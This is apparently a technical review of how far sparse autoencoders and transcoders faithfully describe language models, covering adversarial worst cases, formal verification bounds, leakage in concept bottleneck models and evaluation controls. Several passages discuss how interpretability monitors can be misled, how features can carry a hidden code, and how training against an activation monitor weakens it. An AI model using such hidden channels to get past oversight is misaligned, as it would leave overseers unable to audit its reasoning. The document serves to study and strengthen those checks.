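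Safety researchers already use replacement modules on unfamiliar inputs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, trained an SAE on the GPT-4o base model with documents from its pretraining data. The study then used the SAE to interpret chats with later versions of the model, so both the text and the network differed from those used to train the SAE.

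Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures, which an attacker would search for deliberately. If one prompt in a million causes a mismatch, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the worst cases of three published circuits. One identifies who receives an object in a sentence with two names, one completes a range of years with a later year, and one predicts the next parameter in a Python docstring. They ran each circuit on 1,000 prompts and filled in the rest of the model with activations from 1,000 other prompts. These are the KL divergences from the full model over all million pairs:

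| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

Even the averages are high, partly because the researchers mixed the prompts more freely than earlier tests did. The circuit for names often did worst when the object was a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The circuit for years did better and agreed with the model on the most likely answer even in its ten worst cases.

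### New kinds of text

On new inputs, a simplified copy of a model can mislead by failing where the original succeeds or by succeeding where the original fails. The second error would lead an auditor to expect abilities that the model lacks. By 2023, researchers had seen both errors in copies simplified by singular value decomposition (SVD), a way of keeping only the most important directions in a matrix. The copies that best matched the original on familiar inputs could match it worse on tests of systematic generalization.

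*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs and transcoders on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages newer than the model, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke hallucinations. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, inserting a transcoder changed the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. Inserting an SAE in Llama-3.1-8B changed it by 0.065 nats on the hallucination prompts. These changes are modest, but they are averages for single modules. The main results also don't give the loss changes for the same modules on ordinary text, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the unfamiliar inputs.

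Lim and colleagues explain the damage geometrically. A layer's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and the module's dictionary covers the directions that mattered in its training data. These directions can rotate on new text. For example, if all the activations lie along one direction and new text rotates it by 30 degrees, a dictionary that covers only the old direction misses $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of the squared length of each activation.

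Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and refits it, using about 2,000 activations from the new text and no gradient steps. For GPT-2's transcoder on the hallucination prompts, this cut the change in loss from 0.047 to 0.001 nats. But rotation alone, which aligned the directions perfectly, made the most active features less important to the model's predictions, so misaligned directions are only part of the problem. The method also changes what each feature writes to the model while keeping the inputs that activate it, so an old label may no longer describe the feature's effect. It also needs a sample of the new text in advance, and an auditor facing a new kind of attack doesn't have one.

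The model may itself cope badly with unfamiliar text. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on children's stories without typos, and then put a typo in every word. An SAE needed nearly 30% more active features to describe the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, misspelling just 5% of the words in exam questions reduced accuracy on MMLU from 66.7% to 51.0%, and an SAE again found more active features. They combine the two warning signs, poor reconstruction and unusual features, into one score:

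$$F(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on one example in 1,000 gets a weight of 6.9, and one active on half of them gets zero. An auditor could use a high score as a reason not to trust the SAE on an input. A low score would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because an attacker could look for inputs that keep the score low.

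Inserting a module can also change how a model responds to attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that, across six open models, inserting an SAE cut the median success rate of one automated attack from 55% to 19%. This is useful as a defence, but it means that the modified model is a poor guide to how the original behaves under attack.

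### Small changes in wording

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied smaller changes that should leave the meaning of a sentence alone. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several senses in each, and compared the 20 most active features at that word before and after a change to the text in front of it. There were three levels:

- Minor: replace one word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of word senses.
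- Medium: replace every content word before the chosen word with a synonym.
- Major: have a language model rephrase the sentence.

They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features have an index of $10/30 = 0.33$. These are the averages over layers for the publicly available modules they tested:

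| Model and module | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
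| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2's SAE, an index of 0.13 means that only four or five of the 20 features remain. Neither kind of module is consistently more stable.

But these figures cover more than the paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the variants of a sentence, built the smallest box that contains them, and searched the whole box for the point with the least overlap. If two variants have activations $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the box also contains $(0,1)$, which neither produces. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a box has $2^{768}$ corners, and most probably correspond to no sentence.

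This affects their most striking example, a request that uses "culture" in its laboratory sense. They replaced "someone" with "somebody" to define the region, then searched inside it and found an activation that removed all four biology features from the eight most active. The example therefore doesn't show that an attacker could remove them by changing that word.

Tests with real sentences show more stability. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace one word with a synonym in 50 different ways. Between 66% and 73% of the most active SAE features stayed the same, and none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared five phrasings of the same question and found a consistency score above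 0.90 for the features' activation patterns. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), diagrams for 100 prompts shared a core of features, especially for toxicity and sentiment, but otherwise differed. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to change many features without usually changing the main ones. Adversarially chosen words changed more, leaving only 20% to 30% of the original features in Li and colleagues' tests.

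### Proving a bound over a region

An attack can show that a module fails somewhere, but a failed attack doesn't show that the module works everywhere. Ladner and Althoff therefore adapted formal verification, which computes a bound that holds for every point in a region. For a region $\mathcal{H}$ of possible activations, they call a transcoder *δ-equivalent* to its MLP if

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{H}.$$

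The norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate. For an SAE, the condition is $\|x - \text{SAE}(x)\|_\infty \le \delta$. They require this condition as well as stable features because a module whose features never changed would have perfect overlap but explain nothing.

The verifier works through the module step by step. If each input coordinate $x_j$ lies within $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$, a feature with weights $w$ and bias $b$ must have a value before the ReLU within

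$$w \cdot c + b \;\pm\; \sum_j |w_j|\, r_j .$$

If this range is entirely positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is entirely negative, the feature is off throughout the region. If the range runs from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the verifier can't know which case applies. It can enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines, for instance

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,t \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(t-l).$$

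For a range from −1 to 1, the lines are half a unit apart. Each such feature adds some uncertainty to the result.

Once every nonlinearity has such an enclosure, the transcoder's output is a linear function of $x$ plus an error range, $M_{\text{TC}}\,x + I_{\text{TC}}$. The MLP gets the same treatment, and the verifier bounds

$$(M_{\text{MLP}} - M_{\text{TC}})\,x + (I_{\text{MLP}} - I_{\text{TC}}).$$

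Subtracting the matrices before computing the range gives a much tighter bound on the difference. If the MLP computes $2x$ and the transcoder $1.9x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, their separate ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.9, so the bound on the difference is −1.9 to 2. Subtracting first gives $0.1x$, which is between 0 and 0.1.

The bound is always valid but may be too large. Ladner and Althoff find the smallest $\delta$ that the verifier can prove, and use an attack to search for the largest error in the region. The true worst case lies between the proven bound and the largest error the attack finds. In GPT-2, both numbers grow in later layers, so the modules do become less accurate there. The modules of the other models show the same trend, but the verifier's bounds are looser for them, partly because many use TopK or JumpReLU, which can switch a feature on at a strength well above zero.

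The same calculation shows which features must stay among the top 20 throughout the region. A feature must stay there if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value in that region.

### Training the module for the bound

Next, they fine-tuned GPT-2's layer-6 SAE on 600 sentences to improve the bound. Their loss is

$$(1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{region}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1,$$

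where the second term measures the size of the set of errors that the verifier can't rule out. This *verification-aware training* reduced the median certified error by about 90%. The average number of active features on the original sentences also fell, from 74.4 to 13.9, although the loss had no sparsity term.

This is a large improvement, but the error is still large. The median certified error after training was about 50 in the worst coordinate, even though the median region let each input coordinate move by at most 0.69. The sparse description also applies only at the original sentence. Over the whole region, an average of 5,569 of the SAE's 24,576 features could become active, down from 8,433.

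A further experiment used boxes of the same size around every sentence. These are the median certified errors:

| Largest change in each input coordinate | Original SAE | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

In the smallest boxes, the trained SAE did almost three times worse. Activations hardly vary in these boxes, so training probably made the SAE worse at reconstructing ordinary inputs. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In the largest boxes, both bounds are too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff didn't report how the trained SAE affects GPT-2's loss, which would show how much training reduced faithfulness on ordinary inputs.

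The features themselves gained little protection. Of the top 20, the verifier could prove that only two or three survive every change in the region. (With about 14 active features, a list of 20 usually has to include some inactive ones, so the test is partly about features that an auditor would never read.)

### Is the model itself the weak point?

Ladner and Althoff suggest that the features change because the model itself is fragile. GPT-2 changed its most likely next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful module should show different features if the model computes something different. Llama's exam scores dropped after a few typos, which also supports the idea that models are fragile.

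But changed predictions on a fifth of the paraphrases can't explain why the verifier failed to protect 17 or 18 features out of 20. A changed prediction may also mean little, since a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

Li and colleagues provide evidence that changes in the model don't fully explain the changes in its SAE features. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one concept from the model's activations, to detect concepts such as whether a prompt was harmful. After adversarial changes that replaced most of the top SAE features, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The model still represented the concept, so the SAE's description had changed more than the model's representation of that concept. But a probe for one broad concept can keep working while much else in the activations changes.

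Circuits traced in the model's own components also look fairly stable. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions in prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the connections in the circuits for the original and reworded prompts had a Jaccard index of 75%, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same data.

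The number of protected features may also be low because the box contains activations that no sentence produces, or because the verifier's bounds are loose. A more direct test would be to take an activation that changes the top features, run the rest of the model from that activation, and see whether the model's predictions change too. If the predictions hardly change across many such activations, the module overstates the change.

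### Training the model for the same bound

Ladner and Althoff changed only the SAE, and GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. They suggest that a developer could also retrain parts of the model to get tighter bounds. For transcoders, the joint loss might be

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}(\theta) + \mu \sum_k \bar\delta_k(\theta, \phi), \qquad \bar\delta_k = \max_j\Big(|c_j| + \sum_i |G_{ji}|\Big),$$

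where $\bar\delta_k$ is the certified error at layer $k$, $c$ is the centre of the enclosed difference, and $G_{ji}$ is how far the $i$-th source of uncertainty can move coordinate $j$. Each training step would go as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence and its paraphrases, and build a box around the activations at every layer.
2. Enclose the difference between the MLP and its transcoder over each box.
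3. Update both on the joint loss.
4. Rebuild the boxes, because the new weights produce different activations.

The gradient would push the MLP away from behaviour that the transcoder can't match anywhere in the box. As in Lai and Heimersheim's experiment, the error should be measured relative to the size of the activations. An SAE is different because its target is the activation itself, so the layer's weights don't appear in the formula. Training could reduce the error only by making activations easier to reconstruct, or by making the activations of paraphrases more similar, which would shrink the box.

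Researchers have trained image classifiers for similar bounds since about 2018. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) encourages each ReLU's input to stay on one side of zero throughout a region. This leaves the verifier with fewer uncertain cases and adds very little training time. The paper also notes that certification methods often work well only on networks trained for them. A language model trained for one verifier might therefore show no improvement under another.

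*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) shows why changing a network can tighten a verifier's bounds even if the network's function stays the same. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ both equal $x$. A simple verifier that tracks only ranges gives 0 to 1 for the first but −1 to 2 for the second. The paper proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates it closely and for which such a verifier gives nearly exact bounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, or that it will be small enough to use.

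Tight bounds also take a lot of computation. For a transcoder with $m$ features and vectors of $d$ numbers, an ordinary forward pass takes about $2dm$ multiplications, while computing $M_{\text{TC}}$ takes about $d^2m$. That is $d/2$ times as many, or 384 times in GPT-2 small, not counting any reduction from features that stay off throughout the region. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that training with linear bounds can be hundreds of times slower. Tracking only ranges is much faster but gives looser bounds and can make training unstable. The paper's method combines the two, using fast ranges on the way forward through the network and a tighter linear bound on the way back. It outperformed earlier methods of both kinds on MNIST and CIFAR, two collections of very small images.

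To guarantee the match for a whole language model, the verifier would have to show that everything one layer can output lies inside the box it assumed for the next. Ladner and Althoff haven't shown this, and estimate that their boxes at layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small. Larger boxes would loosen the bounds again. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a language model for such a guarantee.

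Penalizing the mismatch on actual paraphrases, or on the worst activations that an attack finds near them, takes less compute because it doesn't need the verifier, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the sample. Either version depends on the paraphrases meaning the same thing. WordNet lists eight senses of "culture", and a synonym for one sense is often wrong for another. A model trained to treat all these synonyms alike would be easier to certify partly because it no longer distinguished real differences in meaning.

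## Can a match that was trained for still count as evidence?

When researchers fit a sparse module to a finished network and find a small loss gap, they learn something about the network, because nobody trained it to match the module. Replacement-aware training weakens that inference because it rewards any change that shrinks the gap, including changes that make the model no easier to understand. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

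Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the evidence could become. Suppose that, without special training, 80% of networks with readable modules would reach a given loss gap, but only 10% of networks with unreadable ones would. Reaching that gap then multiplies the odds that the modules are readable by 8. If training for the gap raises those shares to 98% and 70%, reaching it multiplies the odds by only 1.4. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

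The gap remains a valid measure of behaviour. The doubtful step is the one from a close match to a good explanation.

### How a model and its modules can adapt to each other

Training may push several concepts into the same feature. L0 would not reveal this, because it counts active features regardless of how many concepts each one represents. If a frozen network writes "French" and "legal language" in two different directions, a transcoder that merges them makes an error. A network that is still being trained may instead write both in one direction and let a later layer use context to distinguish them. The gap and the number of active features then both fall, but the feature becomes harder to describe.

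The strength of a feature can also carry information. Let $a$ and $b$ be two facts about a text, each 0 or 1, and let the network set one feature to $z = 1 + a + 2b$. Its strength is then 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a later MLP can recover both facts exactly:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(z-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(z-2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(z-3), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(z-2) - \text{ReLU}(z-3).$$

Only one feature is active, and the texts that activate it reveal neither fact. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a LessWrong post, quotes a similar warning from the designers of the SoLU activation function that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss features and wrongly believe they understood every feature.

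Making every feature either on or off closes this channel, but the choice of which features are on can still encode about 600 bits per token, because there are about $2^{600}$ ways to choose 64 active features out of 16,384. Picking the next token from a vocabulary of 256,000 takes only about 18 bits. An honest description needs much of this capacity too, so the sparsity limit alone can't exclude a private code.

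Finally, the match may hold only on the kind of input used in training, as happened when researchers removed the LayerNorms from GPT-2 XL. Testing on held-out text from the same source as the fine-tuning data would not have revealed that failure.

More generally, training a model against a monitor that reads its internal activations can weaken the monitor.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

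Researchers have measured this kind of adaptation in image classifiers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that predict in two stages. A function $g$ turns an image into scores for concepts that people chose in advance, such as "bone spurs", and a function $f$ turns the scores into an answer, such as the severity of arthritis. The answer $f(g(x))$ depends on the image only through the concepts. In joint training, both functions learn from

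$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x), c\big),$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $c$ the true concept values. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts first and then stays fixed while $f$ learns from its scores. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values instead.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays with only one concept in the bottleneck at a time. They compared the results with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. These are the root mean square errors:

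| Training | One concept (range over ten concepts) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single number did almost as well as all ten concepts, and it hardly mattered which concept the number was meant to represent. The true value of the tenth concept was one of the two least informative, yet the joint model for that concept had the lowest error of all. The number evidently carried information about the grade as well as the concept, a problem called *leakage*. A larger $\lambda$ would tie the scores more closely to the concepts, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on $\lambda$.

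Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built an artificial case where one can calculate the effect exactly. Three independent numbers are each positive or negative, and the model must decide whether at least two are positive. The bottleneck has concepts for only the first two signs. When these signs agree, which happens half the time, the answer is certain. When they differ, it is a coin toss. In a quarter of all pairs of one positive and one negative case, both cases are coin tosses, so the best possible AUC is

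$$\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875 .$$

A network given the true signs reached exactly that. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75, although that sign is independent of both concepts.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) gives an example of how such a code might work. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts can't separate them. But the first stage can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the second stage can compare the two scores. A person who corrects the "fur" score to exactly 1 erases this hidden signal, and the answer may get worse.

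Some researchers think that leakage can be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model confined to them gives up accuracy. The paper defines task leakage as a concept's score containing more information about the answer than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

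Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if correcting the concepts still improves the answers, and argues that models can keep this property if training includes such corrections. That standard is good for a doctor who wants to correct the model, but less helpful to an auditor who wants to know why the model gave an answer, because part of the reason is missing from the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete set of concepts leaves part of the reason out even when nothing leaks.

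Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders have a further disadvantage, because their features are trained without human labels to fix their meaning. People or a language model add the labels afterwards by looking at when each feature is active. Any information a feature passes to later layers beyond what its label describes is in effect leakage.

### Keeping the prediction loss away from the modules

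Nesov's 2024 proposal offers a partial answer. The prediction loss never trains the transcoders directly, so no gradient pushes them to pass on hidden information, and they are under less pressure to become unreadable.

The X-ray results give this some support. In sequential training, the grade was not used to train the concept scores, and the errors were mostly close to those for the true concepts. Joint training had far lower errors than the concepts could account for.

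But Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage without joint training. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true value of both was always "no", so the true values couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network then learned to tell odd from even using the first network's scores, and was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network hadn't been trained to distinguish odd from even, but its scores varied with where a digit lay among all the others, and the second network learned to use that variation.

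Under Nesov's scheme, the later layers would be in the second network's position, since they learn from whatever the transcoders pass on. The MLPs are also free to change what the transcoders imitate. Written as an optimisation problem, the scheme is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}\big(\phi^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta, \phi),$$

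where $\theta$ stands for the MLPs' weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the transcoders that imitate them best. The prediction loss doesn't appear in the second formula, but it decides which MLPs the transcoders have to imitate. Suppose that MLPs which write two concepts in one direction have transcoders that predict better. The search will then favour those MLPs, and a perfectly obedient transcoder will copy the mixture.

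The scheme therefore falls between sequential and joint training. It usefully stops rewarding a transcoder for inventing its own code, but it still rewards the rest of the model for using one. No run has been published, so nobody knows how much the difference matters.

### Readability scores on random networks

If a small gap doesn't show that features are readable, researchers can try to measure readability directly. The usual method is to score how well a language model's descriptions of the features predict where they are active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this method on untrained networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

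Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature and was then scored on how well it could tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. For the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower. As a control, they also gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, which brought the scores down to about chance.

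A random network can score well because it still turns the same word into similar vectors every time. An SAE can then find features such as "the word 'papers'", which are easy to describe but don't reflect learned computation. Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained networks from random ones, the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature, which is low if the feature responds to a single word. This entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. SAEs may still find more in trained networks, but Heap and colleagues conclude that the average description score doesn't show it.

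This is awkward for replacement-aware training, because pushing a model towards single-word features could both make it easier for sparse modules to fit and raise its description score. The prediction loss would counteract this push, since a model can't predict text well from isolated words, but the effect might be weaker in some layers than in others.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. One version froze the features' output directions at their random starting values, another froze the input weights at theirs, and a third let the output directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.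 The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction. Even so, the results show that an SAE can score well on these tests without having found the network's own features.

Descriptions can also be accurate but too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined labels handwritten by experts and found a collision rate of 82.1%, where a collision means one label fits several features. When a label is as common as "plural nouns", a claim that the model uses "the plural-noun feature" could refer to any of a hundred or more features. The paper attributes these collisions to Goodhart's law, because scoring rewards broad phrases whether or not they identify the feature.

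### From features to written explanations

A stricter test is to make the network run on its explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for one MLP in Pythia-160M:

1. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, to imitate the MLP.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature.
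3. Llama 3 8B read the explanation and a passage of text, and estimated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be at the last token.
4. The estimates took the place of the real activations, and the transcoder's output weights turned them into a vector for the rest of the network.

The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data. With every feature's activation estimated from its explanation, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15%. Replacing the layer's output with zeros raised the loss about as much. When Paulo and Belrose estimated only a random subset of the features, the loss was higher than with zeros. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

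The main cause was false alarms. Only 32 features should be active, so an estimator that is wrong on just 1% of the inactive ones adds about 327 false alarms. To add no more than 32, it would have to be correct on about 99.9% of the inactive features. The explanations achieved around 80%. Paulo and Belrose therefore rescaled each feature's estimates to match how often and how strongly the feature is really active. This removed many false alarms, but it also switched off features that should have been active.

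The experiment is from early 2025 and used a small model to make the estimates, so a stronger model would probably do better. Better calibration also helped, and when the target was the true distribution of activations, the rewritten model beat zeroing. But a module can still imitate a layer much more closely than the sentences about its features describe the layer, and training the network to fit the module doesn't make those sentences more precise.

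In later work, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from those words alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt vector match the original as closely as possible. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves.

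The descriptions don't become more truthful at the same rate as reconstruction improves. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training for reconstruction made the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more details that the text didn't support. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled it, or show that it was making something up. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but long training made some worse.

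These are direct measurements of Goodhart's law acting on an interpretability score, from a setup where only the describing and rebuilding models could adapt. Chen partly fixed the problem by rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of vectors they could fit, instead of for recovering one vector. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

### When the deployed model runs through its modules

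The worry is much smaller if a company discards the MLPs after training and runs the model with its transcoders in place. The transcoders then have no original to misrepresent, so the loss gap is zero on every input, including deliberate attacks, and the features are part of the computation that produces the answer. The features may still be hard to interpret, and the company has to accept whatever performance the model has in this form. For concept bottlenecks, *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports errors comparable to those of standard networks.

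Leakage can still occur in such a model, but the leaked information has to pass through numbers that investigators can record and change. If they edit a feature and the answer changes, the change is in the product's own answer. This is an advantage over a transcoder that only imitates a hidden MLP.

However, it applies only to what passes through the modules. Espinosa Zarlenga counts any path around the concepts as a route for leakage, and a transformer's residual stream is a large one because it runs past every MLP. Transcoders make each layer's contribution sparse but don't limit what the stream already carries. A skip transcoder adds another route through its dense matrix. A bottleneck on the residual stream would close both routes, but the language models that Takahashi and colleagues trained this way lost much of their accuracy.

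Havasi and colleagues measure how much a model depends on information outside its concepts with a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y;\,c)}{I(y;\,c, x)} .$$

The score is the information that the concepts give about the answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the input give together. If the concepts supply 1.5 bits out of 2, the score is 0.75. The researchers also add a separate channel of yes-or-no variables for the missing information, so that the concept scores don't have to encode it. The model can average over this channel when a user needs an answer that depends only on the known concepts. A language model could have a similar channel for whatever its sparse features miss, and researchers could then report how much the model relies on it.

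### Controls

If the deployed model doesn't run through its modules, researchers need evidence from a test that training did not directly optimise for. The easiest check is to discard the modules used in training and fit new ones to the finished model, as Lai and Heimersheim did in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*. This rules out a match that depends on those particular modules. New modules of the same type could still rely on the same mixed features, so it would help to fit a different type as well.

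Repeating a run with other random seeds shows which features are accidents of one run. Refitting only the modules takes fairly little compute. Retraining the whole model takes far more, but it is the only way to tell whether the model learns similar features each time. Features that recur may still have the wrong labels.

Random-weight baselines rule out scores that come from the text or the scoring method. Researchers would fit modules to a random network, and also fit modules with frozen random parts to the trained one, and report all the scores together. For reconstructions, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) subtracts the similarity $s_0$ between reconstructions and the wrong activations:

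$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

A similarity of 0.9 sounds excellent, but if mismatched pairs already reach 0.8, the corrected score is only 0.5.

A nonsense task tests whether the method can produce a convincing explanation of something the model doesn't do. Drori's pruning did this when it found a circuit for an invented pronoun rule. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a similar check to concept bottlenecks by shuffling the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the predictions depend on what the concepts mean. The paper's own model passed, but an older type, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer could predict the class from the exact strengths of the concepts.

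Interventions that training never used, made in both the module and the original network, can rule out features that only correlate with a behaviour. If training includes interventions, as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, researchers have to reserve some kinds for testing. An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on a concept but affects nothing, and the second could change the output but is always 0. Copying the value along the diagonal direction from $(1, 0)$ into $(-1, 0)$ gives

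$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1 and the output changes, although the model never uses this route when its activations are not edited. Checking that edited activations resemble natural ones would catch this case.

The last control is to judge the result by measures that played no part in training. These should be close to what people want from the modules, since a readability score may not predict other kinds of usefulness. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found almost no correlation (about −0.07) between an SAE's interpretability score and how much its steering improved after selecting the best features. Audits like those of Bazzani and Mossing are a better model because they test whether a method uncovers something specific that the researchers can check. Developers also have to keep these audits out of model selection. A developer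 who trains twenty models and keeps the one with the best audit score is optimising for the audit, and needs a different one for the final test.
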